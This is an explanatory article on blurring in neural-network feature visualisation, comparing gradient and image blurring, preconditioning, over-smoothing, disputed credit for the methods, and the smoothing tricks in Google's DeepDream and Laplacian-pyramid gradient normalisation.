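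Blurring the gradient leaves the 4-pixel stripes about a third as strong as the 16-pixel stripes, whereas blurring the image leaves them only about a thirtieth as strong. Gradient blurring also doesn't limit how strong the stripes can become, although the finest ones need 139 times as many steps to reach a given strength as they would without the blur.

Blurring the gradient does not change the points where gradient ascent stops. A Gaussian blur removes no frequency completely, so the blurred gradient is zero only where the original gradient is zero. An image that already maximises the activation therefore stays the same. Blurring the image instead would soften it at the next step, and the run would settle on an image with a lower activation, where each gradient step adds only as much activation as the blur removes.

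A small enough step along the blurred gradient always raises the activation unless the gradient is zero. The rise is proportional to the sum of H·G² over all frequencies, where H is the blur's frequency response and G is the gradient's amplitude, and no term in that sum is negative. Blurring the image can lower the activation, since it may erase patterns that the unit was responding to.

Although a Gaussian blur never removes a frequency from the gradient completely, it can make one too weak to matter in practice. At σ = 2, the finest stripes keep less than three billionths of their original strength, so no realistic optimisation run would restore them. The three-pixel average with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ removes them entirely, so a gradient filtered with it can be zero even when the original gradient isn't.

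All of these figures are illustrations, not predictions, because they assume that the gradient stays the same throughout the run. That assumption holds for first-layer units, whose gradient is constant before the cut at zero. Plain ascent draws such a unit's filter exactly, gradient blurring draws the filter blurred once, and image blurring draws a version in which low frequencies dominate much more heavily. Both kinds of blur therefore make the picture less accurate at that layer. In deeper layers, a half-drawn texture may activate units whose gradients then add more of it.

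### Preconditioning

In optimisation, preconditioning means transforming the gradient so that the ascent moves faster in some directions than in others. It helps when a function is much steeper in some directions than in others, because a single step size can't suit them all. Blurring the gradient is a form of preconditioning that slows the ascent in directions that add fine stripes to the image.

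Another way to look at it, which Olah and colleagues emphasise, is as ordinary ascent in different coordinates. Suppose we don't adjust the pixels x directly, but adjust a second grid of numbers y and obtain the image by blurring it, so that x = blur(y) with a width of σ/√2. To find the gradient for y, backpropagation passes the pixel gradient g through the same blur. Changing y by η times this gradient changes the image by η times a twice-blurred g. Two blurs of width σ/√2 make one of width σ, and so the image follows

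x ← x + η · blur(g)

exactly as in gradient blurring. Any image with a given amount of fine detail needs a much larger amount of it in y. At σ = 1, adding the finest stripes to the image with strength 1 requires a strength of almost 12 in y, while stripes with a period of 16 pixels require only 1.04. The fine directions are stretched out, and so the ascent takes longer to travel along them.

We can also think of preconditioning as a choice of how to measure distance. The plain gradient is the direction that raises the activation most for a given sum of squared pixel changes. That measure counts equally strong changes in fine and broad stripes the same. If we instead weight the squared change by 1/H for stripes of each width, so that the finest stripes count 139 times as much as before at σ = 1, the best direction becomes the blurred gradient.

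This argument does not require a Gaussian. Olah and colleagues suggest choosing the coordinates so that natural images have equal energy at all frequencies. They store the image as a set of stripe strengths, scaled according to how strong each frequency is in photographs, and also separate the colour channels, which would otherwise vary together. Stripe strength in photographs is roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so under plain ascent this scaling multiplies the gradient by roughly 1/ω². Compared with stripes with a period of 16 pixels, those with a period of 4 then move about 16 times more slowly and those with a period of 2 about 64 times more slowly. For a Gaussian of width 1 the figures are about 3 and 129, so the Gaussian slows medium detail less and the finest detail more. A related method, Laplacian pyramid normalisation, adjusts the speed of each frequency band during the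 run.

### Regulariser or faster route?

Gradient blurring is a regulariser under the broad definition, which covers anything that steers the ascent towards more natural images. Olah and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a preconditioner only speeds up the ascent to an image it would have reached anyway, or leads to a different image.

A simple example shows why it is hard to tell. Suppose the activation has a single peak, at which the stripes of every frequency have some ideal strength, and that plain ascent closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap at each step. The gradient now shrinks as the image improves, which is more realistic than a constant one. With σ = 1 and a blank starting image, the stripes reach the following percentages of their ideal strength:

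| Period of the stripes | Gradient blurring, 100 steps | Gradient blurring, 10,000 steps | Image blurring, 100 steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 4 pixels | 95% | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 2 pixels | 7% | 99.9% | 0.07% |

Gradient blurring looks like a strong regulariser against the finest detail after 100 steps, but after 10,000 its effect has vanished and the picture matches the result of plain ascent. Image blurring changes the image that the optimisation converges to, so more steps don't remove its effect.

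In real networks, the objective has many local optima, and Olah and colleagues note that a preconditioner can then change which one the ascent reaches. Two runs from the same starting noise, one with gradient blurring and one without, may therefore end at different images, even though both images are local optima with or without the blur.

Their observations were mixed. Images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the ascent had not converged and that the preconditioner mainly saves time. But when they switched off all other regularisers, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. A difference in speed alone would also do that in a run of limited length, as the 100-step column shows, so the second observation doesn't settle the question, and they left it open. The question matters little to someone who stops after a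 few hundred steps, but it does mean that a gradient-blurred picture depends much more on the length of the run than an image-blurred one does.

Baust and colleagues compared the two kinds of blurring by synthesising images for the "king crab" class of VGG19, using 160 steps, filters of 11 × 11 pixels and random shifts of up to two pixels. Blurring the gradient alone produced only fine details. Blurring the image, or both the image and the gradient, produced coarse and fine structures together, including what appeared to be people holding the crab, who are also common in the training photographs. This fits the calculations, in which image blurring favours broad shapes much more strongly than gradient blurring does. However, the comparison was judged by eye and covers only one class.

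They also measured the effect of filtering on a related task, reconstructing a photograph from a network's internal activations. They took one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, reconstructed it from a deep layer of one network and checked whether a second network could still classify it. They used a smoothing filter that they had designed to blur less than a Gaussian. For reconstructions from VGG19, the second network was right 43.5 per cent of the time when they filtered only the gradient, and 13.8 per cent when they filtered the image as well. For reconstructions from DenseNet121, a deeper network, it was right 4.5 per cent of the time when they filtered only the gradient, and 10.4 per cent when they filtered both. So the better place for the filter may depend on the network.

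### Who blurred the image first?

Accounts differ on which paper introduced image blurring. A chart in *Feature Visualization* credits *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. But in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the same three researchers wrote that Yosinski and colleagues had proposed the Gaussian blur in a different paper, from 2015, and that it makes images too blurry.

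The earlier paper's supplement supports the chart. In the April 2015 version, two months before Yosinski's paper appeared, Nguyen and colleagues described a Gaussian blur "with radius 0.3 after every gradient step". They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, and combined the blur with a decay of 0.001 per step and a filter that set the faintest 20 per cent of pixels to zero. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune worked on both papers, so the disagreement is more about which paper deserves the credit than which people do. In the later paper, Yosinski and colleagues made the width and interval of the blur adjustable and searched for good values.

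A radius of 0.3 is very small, and its effect depends on the software. If the radius means σ, an ideal Gaussian would leave the finest stripes with 64 per cent of their contrast at each step, while a program that samples the bell curve at whole pixels would leave 98 per cent. Under a constant gradient, those stripes would settle at about 1.8 times ηG with the ideal Gaussian and 64 times ηG with the sampled one.

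Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had already used a form of smoothing in November 2014, when they reconstructed images from a network's activations with a penalty on total variation. Yosinski and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty had a similar effect to blurring.

Øygard's role has caused more confusion. He published images of GoogLeNet's classes in July 2015, and the chart in *Feature Visualization* credits him with introducing gradient blurring. But his notebook *deepdraw mixing classes* blurs the image. It adds the scaled gradient, clips the result and then applies a Gaussian filter to each colour channel. His later blog post *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) also describes blurring between iterations, and calls this equivalent to "regularization via a smoothness prior", which is the penalty view.

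Other accounts of Øygard's work also differ. Baust and colleagues list him under image blurring, which matches his code, but they list *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* under gradient blurring, which its supplement contradicts. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues cites Øygard for both methods. So it is unclear who first blurred the gradient.

According to the description of his code, *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, Øygard built on modifications by Kyle McDonald and on Google's DeepDream code, whose released version contains no Gaussian filter. Mike Tyka, a co-creator of DeepDream, thanked both men in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016) as "among the first to use filters" in this way for images of single classes.

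## Which details does blurring remove, and how does that mislead?

Over-smoothing is the loss of genuine edges and fine detail along with the noise. Baust and colleagues describe it as a weakness of Gaussian filtering, and *Feature Visualization* also warns that penalties on high frequencies discourage legitimate edges.

A blur weakens all patterns of the same fineness equally, so removing noise also removes any detail that is just as fine, such as fur. Blurring improves the picture overall only because most of the noise is finer than most of the detail one wants to see.

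At a sharp edge, stripes of every period cross from dark to light at the same place, and together they produce a jump in brightness. In noise, the stripes' positions, called phases, are random. The energy a blur removes does not depend on phase, so a photograph would lose the same amount if its phases were scrambled until it looked like static. But people recognise objects mainly by phase, according to experiments cited in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023).

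### What happens to a sharp edge

Suppose a black area, with brightness 0, meets a white area, with brightness 1, along a straight line. After a Gaussian blur of width σ pixels, the brightness at distance d from the line is Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and d is negative on the black side. The brightness reaches 10 per cent at d = −1.28σ and 90 per cent at d = 1.28σ, so the rise between them takes about 2.56σ pixels.

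A single blur with σ = 0.5 spreads a sharp edge over 1.3 pixels, which is hardly visible. A hundred such blurs, with nothing to rebuild the edge, have the same effect as one blur with σ = 5. They spread the edge over about 13 pixels, nearly 6 per cent of the width of a 227-pixel image.

The edge does at least stay in place, and large areas on either side keep their full contrast. Thin lines and small spots have no such areas to preserve them, so they fade into the background. For an ideal Gaussian, the effects are as follows:

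| Detail | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge, width of the rise | 1.3 pixels | 2.6 pixels | 12.8 pixels |
| Line 1 pixel wide, contrast left | 68% | 38% | 8% |
| Spot 1 pixel across, contrast left | 47% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Stripes with a period of 16 pixels, contrast left | 98% | 93% | 15% |
| Stripes with a period of 4 pixels, contrast left | 73% | 29% | practically 0% |

Blurring can remove an animal's whiskers, the highlights in its eyes and the texture of its fur while leaving its silhouette. Neighbouring details can also merge. Two equal points of light keep separate peaks only if they are more than 2σ apart, so at σ = 5 pixels, two small bright eyes 10 pixels apart become one patch.

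Measurements on photographs also suggest that blurring removes more texture than outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) compared several filters on 800 ImageNet images, with Gaussian widths from 0.66 to 2.33 pixels. The Gaussian blur strongly reduced high-frequency energy, the paper's measure of texture, but preserved edges reasonably well. Median filters and box averages damaged edges much more. These widths are modest by the standards of image blurring, though, since 22 successive blurs with σ = 0.5 are equivalent to the widest.

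### How the gradient restores detail

Gradient ascent can restore detail that the blur removes. When the image is blurred at σ = 0.5 in every step, stripes with a period of 16 pixels keep their strength if the gradient adds 2 per cent of it each time. Stripes with a period of 4 pixels need 36 per cent, and those with a period of 2 pixels need 243 per cent. If the gradient adds less, the stripes weaken until the blur removes only as much as the gradient adds.

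Repeated blurring softens an edge even when the gradient redraws it at every step. Suppose each of 100 steps draws the same perfectly sharp edge in the same place, again with σ = 0.5. The final picture combines the newest edge, blurred once, with older ones blurred up to 100 times. The combined edge rises over about 8.7 pixels, compared with 12.8 if only the first step had drawn it. With gradient blurring, it would rise over only 1.3 pixels.

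In a real network the gradient changes as the edge softens, and may begin to favour a slightly different position, so one can't calculate the final sharpness in advance. A picture can also lose sharp edges and still contain noise, because the checkerboard patterns that strided layers produce can return at every step, just as an edge can. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied activation maximisation to networks trained by trial and error. Of the weak regularisers tried, blurring combined with random scaling and shifts worked best, but some high-frequency patterns from strided convolutions remained after 20 steps.

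### Comparisons by eye

In the supplement to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues compared blurring with other regularisers on a network very similar to AlexNet. They concluded that a Gaussian blur with a small radius makes the images easier to recognise but leaves them too blurry, because it removes sharp edges. They preferred the images they made with a penalty on total variation.

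The comparison was subjective, as they acknowledged, and it used classes for which earlier papers had published images. It also didn't isolate the effect of the blur, since the methods differed in other ways. But the conclusion is plausible for the settings Yosinski and colleagues preferred, in which a blur with σ = 1 every four steps was by far the strongest constraint.

Yosinski and colleagues varied the strength of each of their four regularisers separately, from none to strong, and showed the results for each in a row of images. They reported that too much decay could make the optimisation fail, and that removing too many faint or uninfluential pixels made the images harder to interpret. They didn't list blurring among the regularisers that caused trouble at high strength.

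An image can be blurry and still recognisable, so this is consistent with the later complaint about blurriness. The difference from decay also makes sense mathematically, because strong decay prevents anything from building up, whereas strong blurring still lets broad shapes develop. Excessive blurring may therefore be harder to notice than excessive decay, since it still produces a picture, though a less detailed one.

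A recent example shows that the right amount of blur can depend on what is being visualised, even within one layer. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images by gradually removing noise. They optimised the compressed grid of numbers that the model works on, and blurred the gradient rather than the image, reducing the blur during the run. Some targets were ordinary channels, and others were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

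Mild blurring improved the pictures of ordinary channels, but stronger blurring removed too much detail. The autoencoder features looked best without blur, which erased cable-like structures especially quickly. Blurring may have helped the ordinary channels more because they mixed several concepts and gave less coherent pictures, with more noise to remove. The researchers tuned the settings by eye on a small selection of channels and features from only one layer, so the result may not hold more widely.

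Stronger regularisation did not always remove detail. The visualisation of one autoencoder feature at first showed a muddy texture resembling a crowd. With stronger random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, it showed cables instead, which also appeared in real images that activated the feature. Over-smoothing therefore comes from suppressing high frequencies, and a regulariser that works in another way need not cause it.

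### The flesh-coloured face

Over-smoothing misleads when someone takes a missing detail as evidence about the network. The visualisation of a unit that detects fine texture may show a flat patch of colour, which could suggest that the unit detects only the colour.

Øygard came across a similar ambiguity in *Peeking inside Convnets*. He visualised the 512 channels in the fifth and last convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG-S, blurring the image between steps. One picture clearly showed a collar, but the face above it looked like a "spooky flesh-colored blob". He thought the blob might be an artefact of the visualisation, or the network might not have learned the details of faces, either because it didn't need them or because it lacked the capacity.

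If a fine pattern is faint or missing, the picture alone can't show whether the network barely responds to it or the blur removed it despite a strong response. The strength of a pattern depends on both the network's gradient and the blur. With image blurring at σ = 1, stripes with a period of 4 pixels need a gradient about 30 times as strong as those with a period of 16 to look equally strong. Øygard's blur became narrower during the run, so this exact figure doesn't apply to his picture, but the ambiguity is the same.

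His other pictures give some support to the second explanation. The same method produced a recognisable cocker spaniel's head, a dog's muzzle with its characteristic markings, leopard fur and wood grain, so the blur didn't remove all fine detail. Øygard also counted around 50 channels for dog features. ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds but none for human faces, so the details of a dog's face are more useful for classifying its images. However, the face above the collar may have been smaller than the dogs' heads, and a given blur removes more detail from a small face than from a large one.

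The second explanation may also hold only for this channel, which seemed to detect collars. A face often appears above a collar, so a skin-coloured shape may help to activate the channel even if the eyes and mouth make no difference. Other channels could still represent faces in detail. Yosinski and colleagues found a face channel in their network that responded across changes of pose and lighting, but this doesn't show how much facial detail it used, and VGG-S may differ from their network.

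One way to investigate is to repeat the ascent with a narrower blur. If eyes and a mouth appeared, that would suggest the wider blur had hidden them. If they didn't, the result would be less informative, because the extra noise might now obscure them. A more direct test would be to blur only the face in a photograph of someone wearing a collar and see whether the channel's activation falls.

### Other ways to misread a smooth picture

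Blurriness can also come from what a channel detects rather than from the regulariser. Øygard found some of his pictures hard to interpret until he looked at the real photographs that most activated the same channels. These showed that the network had channels for out-of-focus backgrounds and for close-ups with a shallow depth of focus. For such a channel, a blurry picture may be accurate.

Smoothing may remove objects as well as texture. When Nguyen and colleagues started from pictures of stuffed or cut-open peppers and maximised the "bell pepper" class, the result seemed to be a whole pepper. They suggested that the network might ignore the stuffing or give it little weight, that the starting picture might not have been distinctive enough, or that whole peppers might be easier for the ascent to reach because they are more common. None of these explanations involved the smoothing, which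 in this case came from a total variation penalty. Smoothing is another possible explanation, because stuffing consists largely of small, irregular pieces.

A smooth picture may also hide an unnatural pattern that the network uses. Fel and colleagues point out that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies typical of natural images to reveal a network's spurious features. If a classifier relies on a fine pattern that happens to accompany one class, blurring could make the picture more pleasant but less accurate by removing that pattern. Someone looking for faults in the classifier would then miss this one.

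### One object or many fragments

Despite these risks, strong blurring has an important advantage, which Nguyen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments. A large blur radius, or a heavy penalty on total variation, tended to produce one blurry object in the centre of the image, while weaker smoothing produced many sharp fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. The researchers did not publish these images, but they used the finding to design centre-biased regularisation, which begins with a blurry object and then sharpens mainly the middle of the picture.

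One explanation for the ostrich fragments is that the gradient contains two kinds of change. One intensifies the ostriches already in the image, and the other starts new ones elsewhere. Gradient ascent can't separate the two, so it applies both at once.

Blurring plausibly shifts this competition towards large objects. If a soft round spot's brightness follows a bell curve with a width of 2 pixels, one blur with σ = 1 reduces its peak by 20 per cent, compared with only about 0.25 per cent for a spot 20 pixels wide. A small new fragment must therefore grow much faster than an established shape to avoid fading. This could explain why fewer fragments develop, but not why the remaining object is in the centre. Its position may reflect what the network learned, since most ImageNet photographs show a single centred object.

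Fragments can also mislead a viewer. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe "bell pepper" images with several pieces of pepper scattered across them. These fragments could result from optimising individual pixels, since adding another patch of skin is easier than coordinating changes across the whole image. They don't necessarily mean that the network learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, and not the shape of a whole pepper.

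Yosinski and colleagues used blurring to produce images of beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels, and took this as evidence that the network had learned how distant parts fit together as well as local features. A Gaussian blur contains no information about beetles, so it can't have put the legs in the right places. But it can merge separate parts or remove small ones, so these images are better evidence for an object's overall arrangement than for the number of its parts or its surface texture.

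## How did Google's Inceptionism and DeepDream keep their images smooth?

The DeepDream code that Google released in July 2015 contains no Gaussian blur, although many later tutorials include one. It limits noise by starting from a photograph, taking only a few steps, shifting the image at random before each step and working at several image sizes. Google disclosed less about how it made the single-class images it had published two weeks earlier.

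### Bananas and dumbbells

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published the class pictures in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, on 18 June 2015. To get a picture of a banana, they started from random noise and adjusted it towards what the network classified as a banana. This worked poorly until they also required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, "such as neighboring pixels needing to be correlated". They didn't explain how they imposed this requirement.

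The pictures were clear enough to show a mistake in what one network had learned. Its images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that its training images might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness in a photograph, but are unrelated in static. Blurring static once with σ = 1 raises the correlation between neighbours from 0 to about 0.78, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. A total variation penalty and many other regularisers also make neighbours similar, so the remark about correlated pixels is compatible with a blur but isn't evidence of one.

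The best clue to the actual method came two years later. *Feature Visualization*, which Mordvintsev and Olah co-wrote, says in its chart of earlier work that the Inceptionism post "explored GMM priors for classes". A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, is a statistical model that describes data as a blend of several bell curves, and is unrelated to Gaussian blurring.

For images, the data are typically small patches. A patch of 8 × 8 grey pixels is a list of 64 numbers, and the model gives it the probability

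p(patch) = Σ_k π_k N(patch; μ_k, C_k)

Each N is a bell curve in 64 dimensions. Its centre μ_k is an average patch, its covariance C_k describes which pixels tend to vary together, and π_k is the share of patches that belong to it. One curve might cover flat areas and another vertical edges. Adding the logarithm of p to the target favours images whose patches resemble those in photographs.

A mixture of bell curves over image patches can penalise edges much less than a blur does. The penalty equivalent to blurring uses a single bell curve for the whole image, so it discourages all fine stripes, wherever they are. In a mixture, a patch with a sharp vertical edge can be quite probable because one of the curves describes vertical edges, while a patch of static fits none of them well.

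The chart gives no patch size or number of curves, and "explored" doesn't mean that every published picture relied on the model, so the exact method used for the banana is unknown. Tyka credits Øygard and McDonald in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, which is indirect evidence that the banana was made without a blur. Tyka co-wrote the Inceptionism post and would presumably have known if the team had already used one.

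### From one class to a whole layer

The better-known pictures in the post came from a different procedure. The team chose a layer rather than a class, gave the network a photograph and amplified whatever the layer detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the first step made it look more like one. The layer then responded more strongly, so the next step increased the resemblance further. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole animals or buildings.

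On 1 July, *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) announced the release of the code behind these pictures. The code is in Google's *deepdream* repository as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. Google archived the repository in December 2023, but complete copies of the notebook still circulate under its title, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. Caffe is the software library that runs the network. The notebook covers the altered photographs and the zooming sequences described below, but not the method for class pictures, so we can't use it to learn how the team made the banana.

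### A single step of DeepDream

The notebook uses GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. Each step of the ascent has five parts:

1. Shift the image horizontally and vertically by random whole numbers of pixels, each between −32 and 32. Pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
2. Run the shifted image through the network as far as the chosen layer, which by default is one called inception_4c.
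3. Set the gradient at that layer equal to the layer's activations, and work backwards to the pixels to get the gradient g.
4. Update the image with x ← x + 1.5 · g / mean(|g|).
5. Undo the shift, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 255.

The third part implements the whole-layer target, which amplifies the layer's strongest responses most.

Dividing by the mean size of the gradient makes pixel values change by an average of 1.5 brightness levels per step, whatever the layer or photograph, so the user doesn't have to search for a new step size each time. The division doesn't change the mix of spatial frequencies, because it scales fine and broad stripes equally.

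None of these operations is a Gaussian filter, and the rest of the notebook doesn't contain one. The code imports the part of SciPy that includes a Gaussian filter, but uses it only for resizing and zooming. Another copy of the notebook, which lacks some of the later features, has the same update step.

The target can be replaced without changing the rest of the step. In one variation, the user supplies a guide picture, such as a photograph of flowers. For each position in the layer, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations have the largest dot product with the image's own, then pushes the image towards those activations. The image takes on patterns from the flowers.

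### Jitter

The random shift acts on noise more directly than any other part of the step. Without it, the checkerboard patterns from strided layers and pooling would build up on the same pixels.

Suppose each gradient contains a checkerboard of alternating light and dark pixels, with a strength of 1. Ten steps without jitter build it up to a strength of 10. With jitter, the program randomly shifts the image before each step and shifts it back after the update, so the checkerboard lands in a different place each time. A shift of one pixel swaps the light and dark squares, so the ten contributions have random signs and partly cancel, leaving a typical strength of √10, about 3.2.

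An edge in the photograph, by contrast, moves with the image before each step and moves back afterwards, so the updates that strengthen it always land in the same place and still add up to 10. In this simplified example, jitter reduces the checkerboard to about a third of its former strength relative to the edge, and over 100 steps would reduce it to about a tenth.

The 32-pixel range is wide enough for coarser patterns too. GoogLeNet halves the width and height of its feature maps four times before inception_4c, so the layout of its windows repeats every 16 pixels. The 65 possible shifts along each axis cover all 16 alignments almost equally.

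Jitter weakens only patterns that fail to move with the image, so it can distinguish between patterns of the same fineness, which a blur can't. It has less effect on fine noise that the network responds to wherever it appears. Once such noise is in the image, it moves with the image just as an edge does, and the ascent can keep strengthening it.

### Octaves

The program applies this step at four image sizes, called octaves, each 1.4 times as wide and high as the one before. The notebook's example is a photograph of the sky, 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high. The program shrinks the photograph three times, runs ten steps on the smallest version, then enlarges the result and runs ten more at the next size, and so on up to the original size.

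The point of starting small is that a network's units look for patterns of roughly fixed size in pixels. GoogLeNet learned from images of 224 × 224 pixels, in which an animal's eye might be 30 pixels wide. On the full photograph, an eye of that size would be a tiny speck. On the smallest version it takes up a much larger share of the picture, and it grows as the program enlarges the image:

| Octave | Approximate image size | Final width of an eye drawn 30 pixels wide |
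|---|---|---|
| First | 373 × 210 | 82 pixels |
| Second | 522 × 293 | 59 pixels |
| Third | 731 × 411 | 42 pixels |
| Fourth | 1,024 × 575 | 30 pixels |

The large eye from the first octave is still there when the second begins, and units that respond to smaller patterns can now add lashes or fur to it. Later octaves add still finer detail, so the large structures are in place before the program can draw the finest ones.

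Enlarging the whole picture at each octave would make the photograph itself blurry. The program avoids this by storing the network's additions separately. Write p_k for the photograph at the size of octave k, and d_k for the additions at the end of that octave. The next octave starts from

x = p_{k+1} + enlarge(d_k)

and after ten steps the new additions are d_{k+1} = x − p_{k+1}. Each octave thus gets a fresh, sharp copy of the photograph, and the program only enlarges what the network has added.

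That enlargement is the closest thing to a blur in the DeepDream code. It uses linear interpolation, so a point halfway between two pixels gets the average of their values. At such a point, the finest stripes, which alternate between 1 and −1, cancel out, and stripes with a period of 4 pixels keep at most 71 per cent of their contrast. A point that coincides with an original pixel keeps its value. Overall, one enlargement softens a picture about as much as a Gaussian blur with σ = 0.4.

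Additions from the first octave are enlarged three times, which softens them as much as a blur with σ of about 1.5 pixels in the final image. For the third octave's additions, the equivalent σ is about 0.6 pixels, and the fourth octave's additions are not softened. The large shapes therefore start out soft, but the last ten steps add detail on top of them at full sharpness, including any noise. Noise from the first octave also remains, but it becomes coarser. Stripes with a period of 2 pixels end up with a period of about 5.5 pixels, which looks more like mottling than static.

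The short run also helps. Each step changes pixel values by an average of 1.5 brightness levels, so ten steps can change them by an average of at most 15 levels in each octave. A photograph has far more contrast than that, and its large shapes guide what the layer detects. Activation maximisation from random noise starts without such shapes and usually needs many more steps, during which noise can accumulate.

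### Zooming into a dream

The notebook also shows how to make an endless sequence. It runs all four octaves, enlarges the result by about 5 per cent around its centre, and uses that as the next starting image. At 40 steps per frame, the 100-frame example takes 4,000 steps. After a while the original photograph no longer matters, and Mordvintsev and colleagues made some of their pictures by starting this process from random noise.

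When the notebook zooms in frame by frame, interpolation affects the entire picture, because each frame becomes the base image for the next. The softening accumulates, so after ten frames anything the gradient hasn't redrawn has in effect been blurred with a σ of about 1.7 pixels. Patterns also double in width about every 14 frames. Fine noise from early frames therefore fades or spreads out, while gradient ascent draws new detail at the original scale. The blur comes from the zoom, and the notebook doesn't present it as a regulariser.

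### Why Mordvintsev decided against blurring

DeepDream's methods worked less well without a photograph to start from. In 2016, Mordvintsev wrote a second notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*; the GitHub user izgzhen posted a copy in 2018. The notebook's main purpose was to visualise single channels, starting from a grey image with a little noise. The first example raised one channel's average activation for 20 steps at a single size. The second used three octaves of ten steps each, with random shifts.

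The octaves improved the image, but Mordvintsev found that the results still consisted mostly of high frequencies. A smoothness prior could help, since it effectively blurs the image slightly at every step and lets the low frequencies build up. Mordvintsev objected that this takes more steps to produce a good picture, so in the notebook he proposed boosting the low frequencies of the gradient instead.

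The objection makes sense because blurring the image keeps fine stripes down but doesn't make broad ones grow any faster. Suppose the gradient contains fine stripes of strength 10 and broad stripes of strength 1, and that the program rescales every gradient to an overall strength of 1, as this notebook does. The fine stripes account for nearly all of that strength, so each step adds only about 0.1 units of the broad stripes, which need at least 100 steps to reach a strength of 10. If the program could raise the broad stripes in the gradient to a strength of 1, they would need only ten steps.

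### How Laplacian pyramid gradient normalisation works

Mordvintsev split the gradient into bands, from coarse to fine detail, and gave each band the same strength. He made the split with a Laplacian pyramid, a standard way to represent an image as a series of details at different scales.

The program first blurs the gradient along the rows and columns with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, each divided by 16. It then keeps every second pixel in each direction, which halves the width and height. It enlarges this smaller copy to the original size with the same weights and subtracts it from the original gradient. The difference is the finest band, which contains the detail that the smaller copy couldn't represent.

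The same procedure then splits each successive small copy, for a total of four splits. A gradient of 224 × 224 pixels yields four bands, which are 224, 112, 56 and 28 pixels wide, and a remainder of 14 × 14 pixels that holds the broadest patterns. The finest band mainly contains stripes with periods below about 8 pixels, and this limit roughly doubles with each coarser band.

The weights 1-4-6-4-1 closely approximate a Gaussian blur. Their variance is

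(4·1 + 1·4 + 0·6 + 1·4 + 4·1) / 16 = 1

which corresponds to σ = 1 pixel. They leave stripes with a period of 16 pixels with 93 per cent of their contrast, the same as a true Gaussian, and those with a period of 4 with 25 per cent instead of 29. They remove the finest stripes entirely, whereas the Gaussian leaves 0.7 per cent.

The pyramid keeps both the smooth copy and the difference, whereas a blur would throw the difference away. If the program only enlarged the bands and added them together again, it would recover the original gradient exactly. Someone reading the code could easily mistake the pyramid for gradient blurring.

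But before adding the bands together, it divides each one by its root mean square, the square root of its average squared value. If the five bands had strengths of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, from finest to broadest, they would all then have a strength of 1, making the broadest band 16 times stronger relative to the finest than it was before. The image then moves along the sum of the rescaled bands.

Photographs also have roughly equal energy in each band. The strength of their stripes is roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so each doubling of frequency contains about the same amount of energy. The normalised gradient has about this distribution at every step, and it still includes enough fine detail to draw sharp edges.

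Gradient blurring weakens each frequency by a factor fixed in advance, whereas the pyramid recalculates its factors from the gradient at each step. If fine noise dominates one gradient more than the previous one, the pyramid reduces the finest band more. The method is therefore a form of preconditioning that adapts during the run.

This flexibility has two drawbacks. The program raises a band to full strength even if it contains only a faint, meaningless pattern. The updates also don't shrink as the image approaches a maximum, so the picture never settles. These problems matter less in a short run, and Mordvintsev reported a smooth image after only ten steps per octave. The comparison was by eye, on a few channels of one network.

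The idea influenced Google's later work. According to the contributor notes in *Feature Visualization*, Mordvintsev discovered that normalising the gradient's frequencies had a "radical effect" on pictures of neurons. Olah then reinterpreted this normalisation as ascent in different coordinates, and the two developed the image representations that the article uses.

The 2016 notebook also contains Mordvintsev's new version of DeepDream. It keeps the four octaves, the ten steps and the division by the mean gradient size, but it uses neither blurring nor the pyramid smoothing available in the same notebook. It stores the photograph's detail slightly differently from the 2015 code, as the difference between each version of the photograph and an enlarged copy of the next smaller one. After each enlargement, it adds this difference to the picture. Enlarging a sum by linear interpolation is the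 same as enlarging its parts and adding them, so the result is the same as in the 2015 code, apart from rounding.

### How blurring became part of DeepDream

The association with Gaussian blur began with people who built on Google's code. In July 2015, Øygard made class pictures with a modified version of the code that blurred the image between steps, and many readers saw them alongside DeepDream. Later tutorials presented blurring as part of DeepDream.

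Pedersen's influential *TensorFlow Tutorial #14* lists blurring the gradient among the "details of the DeepDream algorithm", although it mentions that many variations exist. Pedersen's program makes three blurred copies of the gradient, with widths of σ/2, σ and 2σ, and adds them together. Over ten steps, σ grows from 0.5 to 4.1 pixels, whereas Øygard's blur became narrower during the run. Pedersen justifies the formula by saying that it "was found to give nice, smooth images".

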